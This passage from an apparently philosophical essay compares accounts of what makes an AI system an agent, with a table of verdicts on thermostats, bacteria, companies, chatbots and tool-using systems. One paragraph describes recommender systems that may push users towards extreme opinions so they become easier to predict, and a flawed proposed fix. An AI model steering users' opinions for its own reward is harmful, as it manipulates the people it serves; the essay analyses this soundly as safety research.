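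*Agency in Humans and AI*, by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, has a more theoretical purpose, which is to explain how agency and intelligence are connected. In place of a definition they list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its environment, its own state and the things it could do
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
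- estimating the value of each available action
- selecting and starting an action
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

A motion-sensitive light switch responds to a stimulus in a fixed way and has hardly any of these capacities. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room and start itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a modest kind, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along a similar path. They also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. People still choose most AI systems' final goals, but Chai and Railton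 don't treat this as a reason to deny that the systems are agents.

A thermostat would rank slightly above the light switch because it maintains a state. A bacterium would rank near the larva. The chatbot's profile is uneven because it can represent a lot but do little. The fault-repairing system ranks high on most of the capacities.

Chai and Railton set definitions aside, but they still rely on usage. They say that "we do not think of" light switches as having much agency, and that programs which only recognise images are not typically considered agents. They need these appeals to usage because their list of seven capacities could equally well be a list of the components of competence or intelligence. It is a list about agency because these capacities tend to be present in the things we readily call agents and absent from the things we refuse to call agents.

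### New words for agency

An author can also change the vocabulary. Bent's new definition, for example, combines minimum requirements for being an agent with a scale of degrees, and "agenticness" is a natural name for such a degree. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses this word for the combination of Floridi and Sanders's three conditions with a fourth, normativity, which the paper adds because the other three don't mention goals. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* prefers the adjective "agentic" to the noun "agent" because it is more flexible. A hospital's system can be agentic in some respects without being an agent in every respect. A 2025 distinction between "agentic" and "agential" systems could go further by keeping "agentic" for what engineers build and "agential" for agency in the philosophers' sense.

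Like Carnap's "Piscis", these words don't change the meaning of the old word. But they all look like "agent", whereas "Piscis" doesn't look like "fish". Someone who reads that a program is highly agentic will probably expect it to be an agent, just as someone who reads that a drink is highly acidic expects it to contain acid.

Specialists already mix such words up. Chai and Railton use "agential" and "agentic" interchangeably, sometimes for the same profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their version an "agentic profile", and Dung calls his an "agency profile". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reports that earlier authors used even "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and tries to separate them. By its definitions, a program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has a lot of autonomy, while a system that can change its environment with tools but asks for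 approval first may have more agency and less autonomy. The distinction is useful, but Carro and Lagnado use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, even though they also know that the words differ in meaning.

This evidence is about authors, and a survey of readers might give a different result. Researchers could describe a system to readers as "agentic but not agential" and ask them whether it has goals of its own. Until someone does this, it seems unwise to rely on readers to distinguish two such similar words.

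A new sense of an old word is easier to notice when an adjective marks it. Miehling and colleagues adopt Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", so readers can at least tell that there may be other kinds. Barandiaran and Almendros use different words for machines, which carry out "operations", and for agents, which alone perform "actions". They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation. Readers are unlikely to mistake an automaton for an agent, but they may wrongly conclude that it can do only what somebody programmed it to do. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn against underestimating what language models can do.

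### The verdicts compared

The table compares the accounts. Where an author hasn't discussed a case, the entry is the verdict that follows most naturally from their account.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | Chatbot | AI system with tools | Does the author accept the usage test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | no | yes | yes | yes, according to Floridi | yes | only after choosing a level |
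| van Lier | no | open | open | open | open | yes, for philosophers' usage |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | no | yes | sometimes, according to Tomczyk | no | no | yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | no, unless we include its designers | probably not, unless we include evolution | yes | yes, if it adapts when told of a change | yes, on the same condition | partly |
| List and Pettit | apparently yes | probably | yes | unclear | yes | partly |
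| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | low profile | not covered | not covered | middling profile | higher profile | as a starting point |
| Chai and Railton | very low profile | low profile | can be an agent | uneven profile | high profile | informally |

### Which conflicts with usage count?

The accounts disagree most about the bacterium, the chatbot and the AI system with tools. Usage is divided about all three, so it cannot refute any account's verdict on them. Biologists disagree about whether bacteria are agents, so it is defensible to say that they are, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, or that they are not, as Kenton and colleagues' definition implies. Engineers have a settled practice of calling the fault-repairing system an agent, while philosophers disagree about whether it is one. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny this, therefore contradict engineers' usage but not everyone's. It is settled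 law that companies can be agents, but this doesn't support List and Pettit, because an agent in the legal sense is someone who acts on another's behalf.

Other conflicts with established usage are more serious. Most philosophers and ordinary people would deny that a thermostat is an agent, so a definition that includes it needs a justification. Two partners who want exactly the same thing are two agents, though Kenton and colleagues' procedure implies otherwise. AI researchers have long called chess engines agents, but Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions exclude them. Kenton and colleagues' definition also excludes a chess engine if it cannot adapt to a change in what its moves do. No established usage makes a patient's agency depend on how closely a neurologist looks at his brain.

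List and Pettit gain nothing by counting thermostats as agents, because their argument about the three directors would be just as good if representation required more than a thermostat's metal strip. Floridi and Sanders's account lets them discuss the good and harm that machines do without first settling whether machines have minds. Fixing one suitable level of abstraction for everyone would also have allowed this, so it doesn't justify letting agency vary with the observer.

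Kenton and colleagues have a better case, because their definition exposed a mistake in earlier safety research. Systems that recommend videos or articles may push users towards extreme opinions, because such users are easier to predict. Some researchers had proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. In those researchers' diagram, this left the system with no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually build the model from records of past users. If people responded differently to recommendations, the records would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. The system as a whole therefore adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it influences them for a reason.

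That is an advantage, and it comes from looking for adaptation in the training process as well as in the finished program. It doesn't require denying that the finished program is an agent. Kenton and colleagues could say that a trained chess engine is an agent that got its goals from training, and the mistake about recommendations would be just as easy to see.

Barandiaran and colleagues' account explains what makes a goal a system's own, and it separates such goals from those that others gave the system more clearly than the other accounts do. We need this distinction to ask what is good or bad for a system, but not to predict what the system will do next. The account also excludes chess engines and insect-like robots from the agents altogether, and it is unclear whether the distinction justifies this. Barandiaran and Almendros seem to hesitate, because they head their argument with the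 claim that language models "are not (autonomous) agents". An engineer can accept that language models are not autonomous agents and go on calling her system an agent, but to show that they are not agents at all, Barandiaran and Almendros have to persuade her that she has been misusing the word.
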